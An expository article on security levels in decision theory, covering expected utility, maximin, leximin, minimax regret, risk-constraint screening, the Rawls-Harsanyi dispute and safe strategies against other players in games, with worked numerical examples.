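# Security levels in decision making under uncertainty

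## What a security level is

In decision theory, a security level measures protection against bad outcomes. An agent who compares options only by their average results may choose one that has an excellent average but could turn out to be ruinous. The term has two meanings. Game theorists use it for the payoff that an option guarantees in the worst case. Some decision analysts have the agent set a minimum acceptable value for consequences, and use the term for the largest probability of falling below that value that the agent will tolerate.

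### Options, states and expected utility

An *option* is an action or strategy that the agent can choose. The result also depends on things outside the agent's control, which decision theorists group into *states*, cases of which exactly one will turn out to be true. An option and a state together determine a *consequence*. *Decision Theory* (Hansson, 1994), an introduction for students of risk analysis, gives the example of choosing whether to pack an umbrella for a trip. The states are rain and no rain. With the umbrella, the traveller has dry clothes and a heavy suitcase in either state. Without it, the suitcase is light, but the traveller's clothes get soaked if it rains.

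*Utility* is a number for how much the agent values a consequence. Hansson puts dry clothes and a heavy suitcase at 15, dry clothes and a light suitcase at 18, and soaked clothes at 0. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of getting it:

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

If the probability of rain is 0.1, packing the umbrella has an expected utility of 15 and leaving it at home has 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. If the probability is 0.5, the expected utilities are 15 and 9. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore leaves the umbrella in the first case and packs it in the second, and switches when the probability of rain passes one in six.

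A game that Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713 shows why utility is not the same as money. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player wins one gold coin if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds half a coin to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and an agent who maximised expected money would stake a whole fortune on a single round. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging what the winnings are worth to the player, which grows more slowly than the winnings do.

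In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, each consequence can be given a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The zero and the unit of these numbers are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. An analyst can therefore set the worst consequence in a decision at 0 and the best at 1 without changing how the gambles rank.

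### With and without probabilities

All of this requires probabilities, which an agent may not have. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in the textbook *Games and Decisions*, illustrate the difference with an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook has to decide whether to break a sixth into it. A scientific farmer knows that when the first five eggs are good, the sixth is rotten with a probability of 0.008. For him, breaking it into the bowl is a gamble with a 0.992 probability of a six-egg omelette and a 0.008 probability of no omelette and five good eggs wasted. A city boy then takes over, and he has no idea what to expect of the sixth egg, which is speckled brown and oddly large, while the first five were white. He can list the same states and consequences as the farmer, but he has no probabilities to multiply the utilities by.

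In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed calling the farmer's kind of situation *risk* and the city boy's *uncertainty*. Luce and Raiffa follow him, using "risk" when the agent knows the probabilities and "uncertainty" when they are completely unknown or do not even make sense. Most real decisions lie somewhere in between. For example, when Hansson went out one morning without his umbrella, he knew only that the probability of rain was between 5 and 99 per cent. He therefore distinguishes four grades by what the agent knows: which state will occur (*certainty*), every probability (*risk*), something about the probabilities (*uncertainty*), or nothing about them (*ignorance*). So the meaning of "uncertainty" varies from book to book.

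### The two senses

The older sense of "security level" doesn't require probabilities. Luce and Raiffa define the security level of a player's strategy in a game as the least the player can receive by choosing it, whatever the opponent does. A less ambiguous name for this quantity is the *guaranteed payoff*. It is the smallest of an option's utilities across all states or all of the opponent's moves. An agent who follows the *maximin* rule chooses the option with the highest guaranteed payoff. According to Hansson, von Neumann first proposed the rule for play against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it in 1950 to decisions where the outcome depends on nature instead of an opponent. This is why game theory and the theory of decisions under ignorance share the term.

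The newer sense comes from a smaller literature, on computer-supported decision analysis with imprecise data, much of it the work of a group in Stockholm in the 1990s. Danielson (1997), in *Computational Decision Analysis*, presents DELTA, a method and a program for decision makers who can give only rough figures for probabilities and values. He lists among the uses of DELTA and its forerunners a choice of national health care policies and a purchase of railway equipment for five billion Swedish kronor. Here the agent sets two numbers. The *value threshold*, r, is the value below which a consequence counts as unacceptable. The *probability threshold*, s, is the largest total probability of unacceptable consequences that the agent tolerates, and it is s that carries the name "security level" in this sense. An option passes if

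P(value < r) ≤ s

and the agent drops it otherwise. *Screening* is the removal of the options that fail, before the agent ranks the rest by expected utility.

The terminology varies even within the group. Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer (1997), in *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation*, call such a condition a "risk constraint". Their simplest example excludes an option if it has a consequence with a value below 0.10 and a probability above 0.15. They add that checking consequences one at a time is not enough, because an option may have several dire consequences, each improbable enough to pass. Suppose that s is 0.01 and that an option can go disastrously wrong in three separate ways, each with a probability of 0.008. Each probability is within the limit, but their sum is 0.024, more than twice the limit, which is why the definition uses the total probability.

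The two senses of "security level" are easy to confuse because both concern an option's bad outcomes. In the first sense, it is the payoff an option guarantees, which the agent works out and measures in utility. In the second, it is a probability threshold, s, which the agent sets in advance and requires options to meet. Security increases with the guaranteed payoff but decreases as s rises.

The two senses meet only when the agent sets s at zero. No unacceptable consequence may then have any probability, so an option passes only if its guaranteed payoff, ignoring states that cannot occur, is at least r. In that respect, the older sense is a limiting case of the newer one, although maximin requires the highest guaranteed payoff, while screening accepts any that is at least r.

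### One decision, three choices

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the conclusions from these ideas can differ. An agent has three options, A, B and C. There are three possible states, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the utilities run from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best.

| Option | State 1 (0.70) | State 2 (0.25) | State 3 (0.05) | Expected utility | Guaranteed payoff |
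|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The expected utility of A is 0.70 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.00 = 0.85. The expected utility of B is 0.595 + 0.20 + 0.015 = 0.81. C yields 0.60 whatever happens. An agent who maximises expected utility chooses A.

An agent who follows maximin looks only at the last column and chooses C. The agent would still choose C if state 3 had a probability of one in a million. A common complaint against maximin is that it ignores probabilities in this way.

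Suppose the agent screens the options with r = 0.2 and s = 0.01. Option A has one consequence below 0.2, the zero in state 3. Its probability is 0.05, which is more than the 0.01 the agent tolerates, so the agent rejects A. B yields at least 0.30 and C at least 0.60, so both pass. The agent then chooses B because it has the higher expected utility, 0.81 against 0.60.

Choosing B over A lowers expected utility by 0.04 and raises the worst result from 0.00 to 0.30. Choosing C over B raises the worst result by another 0.30 but lowers expected utility by a further 0.21, about five times the first decrease. Taken together, the columns of averages and guarantees show how much expected utility the agent gives up for security at each step, but they don't prove that B is the right choice.

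Screening can select any of the three options depending on the two thresholds, so an agent needs some basis for choosing the thresholds. With s at 0.05 instead of 0.01, option A just passes and is chosen because it has the highest expected utility. With r at 0.4 and s still at 0.01, B fails as well as A, because B's 0.30 in state 3 is now unacceptable, and only C is left.

### Why some authors want more than expected utility

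An option that yielded 0.85 for certain would have the same expected utility as A. An agent whose utilities already express all its attitudes to risk should rate the two options equally. But Hansson and Ekenberg and colleagues doubt that expected utility is always a sufficient guide, for two main reasons.

One of them is the rare disaster. The usual practical argument for maximising expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run, and Hansson accepts this argument when there is a long run. Suppose that a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the calculations are right, making them compulsory will save about 100 lives a year, because chance variations even out over so many accidents. Now suppose that an agent must choose, just once, between a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills fifty people and a 0.1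 probability of an accident that kills one. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 for the first option and 0.1 for the second. But the agent does not know, when choosing, which option will lead to fewer deaths, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by the expected number if the choice stands alone.

He grants that a decision need not stand alone. An agency that regulates hundreds of chemicals can apply one rule to all of them and let the errors even out. A larger set can absorb a larger disaster, but only up to a limit. His example of a disaster beyond that limit is nuclear war, which no number of good decisions elsewhere would offset.

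Likewise, option A's average result over a thousand independent repetitions would be close to 0.85, but an agent who faces the decision once has a one in twenty chance of getting nothing. Ekenberg and colleagues, who have insurers and company managers in mind, use this contrast to support the rule that an agent should avoid a strategy whose possible consequences are serious enough, even if those consequences are improbable and the strategy's expected utility is acceptable.

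The other reason is that estimates of the probabilities of rare disasters are often poor. Ekenberg and colleagues observe that an organisation's exposure and a fair insurance premium are fairly simple to calculate when losses are frequent and moderate. But there are too few past catastrophes to go by, and they warn that precise figures can then mislead and do harm.

Expert judgement does not reliably fill the gap. Hansson reviews studies of *calibration*, which test whether, for example, events that people call 90 per cent probable happen nine times in ten. Weather forecasters and bookmakers do well in their own fields. Physicians were overconfident about their diagnoses, and geotechnical engineers about the strength of a clay foundation. In one of the more careful experiments on predicting public events, as subjects' stated confidence rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of correct predictions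 rose only from 0.5 to 0.75. A 1975 study of reactor safety in the United States assumed a range of likely failure rates at each level of its analysis. The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues pointed out that if experts draw such ranges too narrowly at several levels, the errors compound instead of cancelling out.

How much an error matters depends on the decision. In the example, let the true probability of state 3 be higher than 0.05 and that of state 1 lower by the same amount. B overtakes A in expected utility once state 3 reaches a probability of about 0.14. So an agent who put a disaster at one in twenty when it was really closer to one in seven would have chosen A on the strength of a bad estimate. The screening of A is less delicate in this instance, since A fails for any probability of state 3 above 0.01. (An estimate that lay close to the threshold would be another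 matter.)

Neither reason leads Ekenberg and colleagues to give up expected utility. They hold that no evaluation rule is perfect and that this one is at least as good as many of its rivals, so they use it to rank the options but add thresholds that an option must meet first. The need for thresholds is disputed, because a defender of expected utility can answer that an agent who dreads the zero in state 3 has assigned that outcome too high a utility.

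## The guaranteed payoff of an option

To apply maximin, an agent lists what each option yields in every state, notes the smallest figure for each option and chooses the option where that figure is largest. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on the rule, works through this example:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
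| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

An agent who follows maximin chooses option 1, which guarantees 4. Options 2 and 3 each pay more than option 1 in three of the five states, but this does not affect the choice.

In symbols, with u(x, s) for the payoff of option x in state s, the agent looks for

max over x of [ min over s of u(x, s) ]

The inner minimum is the guaranteed payoff of x. With infinitely many states, x may have no smallest payoff, as when its payoffs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The guaranteed payoff is then the highest number that no payoff falls below, which is 0 in this example.

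The same problem can take another form, which is often easier to compute. The agent picks an option x and a number t, and tries to

maximise t, subject to u(x, s) ≥ t for every state s

For option 1 in the table, t can be at most 4, because a higher t would exceed the payoffs in states 2 and 3. The highest t that an option allows is always its smallest payoff, so the two problems have the same answer. The second form replaces the inner minimum with a list of inequalities, one for each state, and the agent can add other requirements to the list. In another of Sniedovich's examples, an option has a payoff of 8 or 9 in every state but violates a requirement in two of the four states, so the agent rejects it and settles for an option that guarantees 4.

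### From games to nature

The idea of making the worst result as good as possible is older than game theory. Sniedovich traces it to the eighteenth century, when Leonhard Euler and Johann Heinrich Lambert worked on reconciling conflicting measurements while keeping the largest remaining error as small as possible. Von Neumann's version, from the 1920s, concerned games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player in such a game has reason to prepare for the worst because the opponent is trying to bring it about.

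Wald's model has no such opponent. The agent knows all the possible states but nothing about how likely any of them is, and must choose before learning which is true. In 1939 Wald justified the rule only briefly, saying that it is reasonable to minimise the maximum risk when the uncertainty is so severe. Leonard Savage, another founder of modern decision theory, wrote in 1951 that no one else had proposed a rule of comparable generality since Bayes's, published in 1763. By 1961 he was calling Wald's rule an acknowledged failure as a way of keeping subjective opinions out of statistics.

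In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Luce and Raiffa treat maximin as one of several candidate rules for an agent without probabilities, and give counterexamples to all of them. The rule has nevertheless been successful in engineering and operations research. Analysts in *robust optimisation* look for a plan that works for every value of an uncertain quantity within stated limits, and usually do so by solving a maximin problem.

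### Raising the guarantee by randomising

An agent can sometimes guarantee more by choosing at random. Game theorists call a single option a *pure strategy*, and a plan to choose among options with set probabilities a *mixed strategy*. The game below, which has the same payoffs as one of Sniedovich's examples, illustrates this. The agent chooses a row, the opponent chooses a column, and the numbers are the agent's payoffs.

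| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The best pure guarantee is 2, from row 2. Now let the agent play row 1 with probability p and row 2 with probability 1 − p. The expected payoffs are

against column 1: 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

against column 2: 1p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

As p increases, the first of these rises and the second falls. The smaller of the two is therefore highest where they are equal:

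2 + 2p = 3 − 2p, so p = 1/4

With p = 1/4, the agent expects 2.5 against either column. No other plan can guarantee more, because both rows average 2.5 against an opponent who plays each column with probability 1/2.

With more rows and columns, the agent can use the second form of the maximin problem. Let uᵢⱼ be the payoff of row i against column j, and let there be m rows. The agent chooses the probabilities p₁ to pₘ and the number t to

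maximise t

subject to p₁u₁ⱼ + p₂u₂ⱼ + … + pₘuₘⱼ ≥ t for every column j,

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = 1, and no pᵢ below 0

This is a *linear program* because the unknowns are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added up. Standard software solves such problems quickly even when they are large. In the example, the two main constraints are 4p₁ + 2p₂ ≥ t and p₁ + 3p₂ ≥ t, and the solution is p₁ = 1/4, p₂ = 3/4 and t = 2.5.

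Randomising does not always raise the guaranteed expected payoff. Luce and Raiffa give a case in which one option pays 0 or 100, depending on the state, and the other pays 1 in both states. In the state where the first option pays 0, any chance of choosing it brings the expected payoff below 1, so the agent gets the highest guarantee by choosing the second option with certainty.

The mixed guarantee is also weaker than the pure one because it applies only to the average payoff. Row 2 never yields less than 2, but the mixed strategy yields 1 whenever chance selects row 1 and the opponent has chosen column 2. This happens a quarter of the time if the opponent always plays column 2. According to the article *Principle of the largest sure result* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the calculation assumes an agent who accepts averaging, and analysts normally average over chance events only when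 an operation is repeated often.

If the payoffs are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, an agent who accepts their conditions values a gamble at its expected utility, so an expected 2.5 is as good as a certain 2.5. Such an agent can average over a coin toss, whose probabilities are known, and still consistently refuse to average over states whose probabilities are unknown. But an agent who wants to guarantee an actual result of at least 2, because anything less would be ruinous, should choose row 2.

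### Is it worth tossing a coin against nature?

Randomising prevents an opponent from predicting which row will be chosen. An opponent who can predict row 2 will play column 1, and one who can predict row 1 will play column 2.

Luce and Raiffa point out that in a game of pure conflict, the agent's and the opponent's cautious strategies are good replies to each other, so the opponent has a reason to play cautiously. This does not hold when the agent faces nature, which does not try to predict anyone. Luce and Raiffa still think such a conservative rule might make sense for some decisions, but the argument for it has to come from outside game theory.

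Whether a coin helps depends on what the agent assumes about the order of events. Sniedovich describes Wald's model as a game in which the agent moves first and nature responds with the worst state for that move. If nature could choose the state after the coin had landed, row 1 would always yield 1 and row 2 would always yield 2, so the mixed strategy would average 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75, which is worse than playing row 2. The figure of 2.5 is correct only if the true state doesn't depend on how the coin lands, which is normal for weather or geology.

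Even then, an agent with any opinion about the probabilities has little reason to use the coin. Let q be the probability of column 1. Row 1 then has an expected payoff of 1 + 3q and row 2 of 3 − q. If q is above 1/2, row 1 is worth more than 2.5, and if q is below 1/2, row 2 is. The mixed strategy therefore never beats the better row, and matches it only when q is exactly 1/2. So the case for randomising against nature is strongest for an agent who will not commit to even a rough view of q.

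Luce and Raiffa report a similar doubt from the statistician Herman Chernoff. He suspected that statisticians need to randomise because their limited powers of calculation lead them to oversimplify their problems and treat different states as the same.

### How much depends on the list of states

Maximin does not use probabilities, so a single unlikely state can determine the choice. Sniedovich illustrates this with five projects for protecting a public facility from natural disasters. The figures are total costs in millions of dollars, including damage, so the agent wants to minimize the largest cost.

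| Protection | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The agent chooses very high protection. Compared with high protection, this option saves $1 million in state 5 and costs an extra $6 million in every other state. Sniedovich suggests thinking of the extra cost as an insurance premium, but an insurer would want to know how likely state 5 is before setting the premium. The economist Kenneth Arrow complained in 1951 that, in a simple choice between an option that yields either 0 or 100 and one that always yields 1, no number of observations would ever change the agent's choice.

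Whoever draws up the list of states therefore has a great deal of influence over the decision. If the analyst leaves out state 5 as too far-fetched, the largest costs become 9, 8, 8, 6 and 12, and the agent chooses high protection. If the analyst instead keeps state 5 and adds a sixth state, a disaster so severe that every project fails and the damage is $100 million, the largest costs become 100, 101, 103, 106 and 112. Despite the rule's reputation for extreme caution, the agent then chooses no protection, because in the worst case the money spent on defences is wasted.

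An agent cannot escape this problem by listing everything that might happen because, as Hansson observes, almost any decision could have unforeseen catastrophic consequences. Raising government officials' pensions might somehow lead to nuclear war, and so might leaving them unchanged. He suggests taking unknown possibilities seriously when one option carries more of them than another, when the phenomenon is new, when its effects have no clear limit in space or time, and when it disturbs a complex system that may not recover. Releasing a genetically altered earthworm to replace the common one meets these conditions far better than a pension increase does. But applying them requires judging which possibilities deserve attention, which brings back some of the weighing that maximin was meant to avoid.

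If an analyst splits "rain" into "light rain" and "heavy rain", with the same payoffs in both, every option's minimum stays the same. This gives maximin an advantage over its main rival for agents without probabilities, the *principle of insufficient reason*, which treats all the listed states as equally probable. Under that principle, splitting rain in two lowers the probability of dry weather from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent has learned nothing about the weather.

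However, a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's choice can change which option maximin selects. In the two-row game, with nature in place of the opponent, suppose that the agent will receive an extra 5 if column 2 turns out to be true, whichever row the agent picks. The rows become (4, 6) and (2, 8), and row 1 now has the best pure guarantee instead of row 2. Luce and Raiffa present both sides of the argument over whether a sensible rule may do this. On one view, a cautious agent should attend to the less desirable state, and the bonus has changed which state that is. On the other view, the bonus gives the agent no reason to change rows, since the choice of row doesn't affect whether the agent receives it.

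Savage's alternative, *minimax regret*, avoids the problem. The agent measures each payoff by how far it falls short of the best available payoff in the same state, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. A bonus paid on every option leaves the shortfalls unchanged. Hansson applies both rules to three imaginary methods of storing nuclear waste, with these utilities:

| Method | Stable rock | Geological catastrophe | Human intrusion |
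|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −700 | −900 |
| 3 | −20 | −50 | −110 |

Maximin favours method 1, whose worst result is −100. Savage's minimax regret rule favours method 3, which is never more than 20 below the best available result, while method 1 is 50 below it in a geological catastrophe. But under minimax regret, removing an option that the agent would not have chosen can change which of the others the agent prefers, a defect that Chernoff considered very serious.

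### Breaking ties with the second-worst payoff

If every option could end in the same disaster, all the guaranteed payoffs are equal and maximin ranks all the options equally. This is common once an agent takes remote possibilities seriously, since both going out and staying at home might end in a fatal accident. Maximin can even fail to rule out an option that is obviously worse. Luce and Raiffa compare an option that pays 0, 1 and 3/4 in three states with one that pays 0, 1 and 1/2. The second is worse in the third state and equal in the others, but both guarantee 0, so maximin allows either.

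The usual fix is *lexicographic maximin*, or *leximin*. The agent sorts each option's payoffs from worst to best and compares the worst payoffs first. If they are equal, the agent compares the second-worst, and so on. The sorted payoffs of the options above are (0, 3/4, 1) and (0, 1/2, 1), so the agent chooses the first option.

Leximin does not use probabilities, and the second-worst state may be as far-fetched as the worst. It also looks beyond the worst payoff only when the options tie exactly on it. Suppose one option pays 0 or 4 and another pays 0 or 3, with the zeros in the same state. The agent chooses the first. If the second option's zero is raised to one millionth, the agent switches to it and gives up a whole unit in the other state.

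Unlike maximin, leximin can also rank options differently depending on how finely the analyst divides the states. Suppose option X pays 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and option Y pays 4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Both guarantee 0, and the agent prefers X because its second-worst payoff is 10, while Y's is 4. If the analyst splits state 1 into two states with the same payoffs as before, X's sorted list is (0, 0, 10) and Y's is (0, 4, 4), so the agent prefers Y even though only the description of the states has changed.

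A theorem by Arrow, which Luce and Raiffa report, explains why a more refined way of breaking ties will not solve this. If a rule disregards the labels on the states, gives the same answer when states with identical payoffs are merged, and meets four further conditions on how it selects options, then it can depend only on the smallest and largest payoffs of each option. A rule that also uses the payoffs in between, as leximin does, has to break one of the conditions.

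Keeping all of the conditions has its own drawback. Suppose there are a hundred states, and one option pays 0 in the first state and 1 in the other ninety-nine, while a second option pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the others. Most people would want the first option, and leximin also ranks it higher. But the economist Leonid Hurwicz held that an agent who is completely ignorant about the states can merge the ninety-nine into one, and then has no reason to prefer either option. Anyone who finds that hard to accept is probably assuming that ninety-nine states are together more likely than one, which is already a judgement about probability.

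### Harsanyi's objection to Rawls

By the 1970s most decision theorists had adopted expected utility, but maximin had gained an important defender in moral philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for the basic institutions of their society if they did not know their own talents or social position, an imagined situation he called the *original position*. He argued that people in this position would follow maximin and judge each possible society by how its worst-off members fare. The result is his *difference principle*. To break ties, he favoured a lexicographic version, which then compares the second-worst-off, then the third.

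Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, began by objecting to maximin as a general decision rule. In his example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so an agent who follows maximin must refuse it, no matter how safe the plane or how good the job. Harsanyi added that someone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street. He thought it extremely irrational to let behaviour depend entirely on a contingency without regard to how improbable it is.

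He reaches this verdict only by assuming that the New Yorker faces no risk of dying at home. Without that assumption, both jobs have the same worst outcome, so maximin neither forbids the flight nor gives a reason to take it. But the traveller needs to compare two small probabilities of death, and maximin offers no way to do that.

Harsanyi also attacked the difference principle directly. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi took the principle to require treating the cancer patient, who is worse off, while common sense favours the patient who would recover fully. This case is less damaging than the one about the jobs, because Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and a rule for designing institutions need not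 determine which patient a doctor should treat.

Rawls warned that counterexamples alone prove little, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and the question is which is the best approximation overall. Harsanyi replied that this excuses errors of detail, but that his examples targeted the theory's most basic principles.

The more substantial defence is that Rawls never recommended maximin for every decision. He thought it suitable when three conditions all hold: the agent has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The New Yorker fails at least the second condition, since the better job matters a great deal. Rawls argued that the parties in the original position meet all three, because they are choosing once, for themselves and their descendants, and some of the societies they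 might choose would be intolerable for their worst-off members.

Harsanyi accepted that maximin gives reasonable results in some situations, but argued that it does so only where its choice has about as much expected utility as the best available option. His argument has some merit. If an intolerable outcome has utility 0, the guaranteed minimum 0.99 and the best outcome 1, the second and third conditions are both met. An agent who maximises expected utility then chooses the guarantee, as a maximin agent would, unless the probability of the intolerable outcome is below 0.01.

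Harsanyi and Rawls still disagree about the condition on probabilities. Harsanyi has the parties assume an equal chance of being anyone, so that the best society is the one with the highest average utility. Rawls does not allow this assumption. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that their disagreement is moral, not a technical one about decision theory. On his account, equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, in which only the total of individual utilities counts, whereas Rawls's model without probabilities expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. A follower of Rawls can therefore agree that the New Yorker should take the job in Chicago and still refuse to let the parties in the original position gamble on who they will be.

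## Keeping the guarantee when playing against other agents

An agent that faces other players can secure its guaranteed payoff or try to predict what the others will do. The usual prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a strategy with the highest guarantee is also an equilibrium strategy, so the agent doesn't have to choose between them. In other games the two strategies can differ, and the equilibrium strategy may give the agent a low payoff if another player makes a mistake or has unexpected aims.

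### When caution costs little

In 1985 Robert Aumann presented a game in which the agent can guarantee its equilibrium payoff without playing its equilibrium strategy. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Row 2 | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, each player picks each option with probability 1/2 and expects a payoff of 3. If the agent instead plays row 1 with probability 3/4, it expects 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 6 = 3 against column 1 and 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3 against column 2, so it expects 3 whatever the opponent does. The equilibrium strategy guarantees only 2, its expected payoff against column 2.

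The cautious strategy also requires less knowledge, because the agent can calculate the 3/4 from its own payoffs alone. To calculate its 1/2 in the mixed equilibrium, it must use the opponent's payoffs, since each player's probabilities have to leave the *other* player indifferent between options. If it misjudges those payoffs, it will play the wrong mix.

Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, a paper with a preliminary version from 2002, asks how often an agent can do this. He had in mind programs that, for example, route messages through a network they share with other people's programs, which may malfunction or behave irrationally. He proves that the guarantee equals the agent's payoff in an equilibrium for every two-player game with two options each, under three conditions. No option may be at least as good as another in every case and better in some, a player's two options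 must never pay that player the same against a given option of the other player, and the agent must need to randomise to get its best guarantee. If the agent's payoffs are a and b in row 1 and c and d in row 2, both quantities equal

(ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d)

which in Aumann's game is −24 / −8 = 3.

The condition about randomising is necessary, as another of Tennenholtz's games shows:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
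|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| Row 2 | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Here the agent can guarantee itself at most 50, by always playing row 2, while its expected payoff in the only equilibrium is 52. But it gives up less than this difference by playing row 2. If the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, choosing column 1 with probability 0.2, row 2 also yields 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52. If the opponent expects row 2, it will choose column 1, which gives the agent 60. The agent's own equilibrium strategy, an even mix of the rows, guarantees only 45.

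A more serious limitation of the theorem is that it compares the guarantee with only one equilibrium, when others may give the agent a higher payoff. One of Tennenholtz's applications is a vote between two players who must agree on a leader and get nothing if they disagree. Suppose any agreement is worth 1 to each of them. An agent that votes at random guarantees itself 1/2, which is also its payoff in the equilibrium where both vote at random. But there are also equilibria where both vote for the same candidate and each gets 1. An agent with good reason to expect a particular vote from the other player would give up half of what it could get if it voted at random to keep its guarantee. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) proposes a compromise in which the agent assumes that, with a stated probability, each opponent plays the worst possible strategy for the agent, and otherwise plays a best response.

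### Guaranteeing a share of the equilibrium payoff

With many players, the guarantee may be lower than the equilibrium payoff, so Tennenholtz measures the ratio between them. He calls a strategy *C-competitive* if, as the number of players grows, it guarantees at least 1/C of the lowest payoff the agent could expect in an equilibrium.

In his main example, n players each send a message along one of two lines. The fast line is worth X to a single user and the slow line αX, where 0.5 ≤ α < 1, and the users of a line divide its value equally. In equilibrium, the players split between the lines so that each gets about X(1 + α)/n.

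The cautious agent takes the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) and the slow line with probability 1/(1 + α). It uses the slow line more often, which seems odd, but this makes crowding on either line equally harmful to it. The worst the others can do is split evenly between the lines, which leaves the agent with about 4αX/((1 + α)n). The ratio of the equilibrium payoff to this guarantee is

(1 + α)² / (4α)

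which is at most 9/8, when α is 0.5. With many players, the agent can therefore guarantee at least 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff.

Other settings are less favourable. If the slow line can be arbitrarily slow, the bound is 4/3. For an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, the bound is e, or about 2.72, so the guarantee may be as low as 37 per cent of the equilibrium payoff. Even this bound assumes that the agent knows the distribution of its rivals' valuations. It also assumes that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them, although the approach was meant to avoid assumptions about rationality.

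### Spending what the opponent gives away

An agent that only protects its guarantee can miss large gains against a weak opponent. In repeated play, the agent can model the opponent's habits and play the best reply to that model, but the model may be wrong, or the opponent may be faking a weakness. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, present methods for exploiting a weak opponent in a zero-sum game without giving up the guarantee, which they had earlier conjectured was impossible.

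Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe and extend these methods. The agent keeps a running credit, k, which starts at 0. In each round, it may play a strategy only if the worst-case expected payoff is no more than k below the guarantee, v. It then updates the credit:

new k = old k + u − v

In a simple matrix game, u is the expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the move the opponent has just made.

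For a made-up example, take the game with rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), where the agent guarantees 2.5 by playing row 1 a quarter of the time, and add a third column:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Column 3 is a blunder by the opponent because it gives the agent more than the other columns do in both rows. The guarantee is still 2.5. The agent has no credit in the first round, so it must play the 1/4 mix. If the opponent plays column 3, the agent expects 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 4 = 4.25, and the credit rises to 1.75.

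In the second round, the agent may play any strategy with a worst case of at least 2.5 − 1.75 = 0.75. Row 1 qualifies, with a worst case of 1, and it is the best reply to column 3. If the opponent blunders again, the agent gets 5 and its credit grows to 4.25. If the blunder was a trap and the opponent now plays column 2, the agent gets 1 and its credit drops to 0.25. Its expected total for the two rounds is still 4.25 + 1 = 5.25, compared with a guarantee of 5. It then has to play row 1 with a probability between 1/8 and 3/8, which keeps the worst case at 2.25 or more.

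The credit never becomes negative, because the agent never risks more credit than it has. The credit is the amount by which the expected total exceeds v per round, so that total never falls below the guarantee.

The agent must count expected winnings, not actual ones. Suppose the opponent plays column 1 in the first round. The mix is worth exactly 2.5 against column 1, so the agent gains nothing extra in expectation. But a quarter of the time, the agent plays row 1 and receives 4. If it treats the extra 1.5 as credit and plays row 1 again, an opponent who switches to column 2 can hold it to 1 in the second round, for a total of 5. The rest of the time, the agent receives 2 and returns to the mix, for an expected total of 4.5. On average, it gets 4.625, less than the guaranteed 5.

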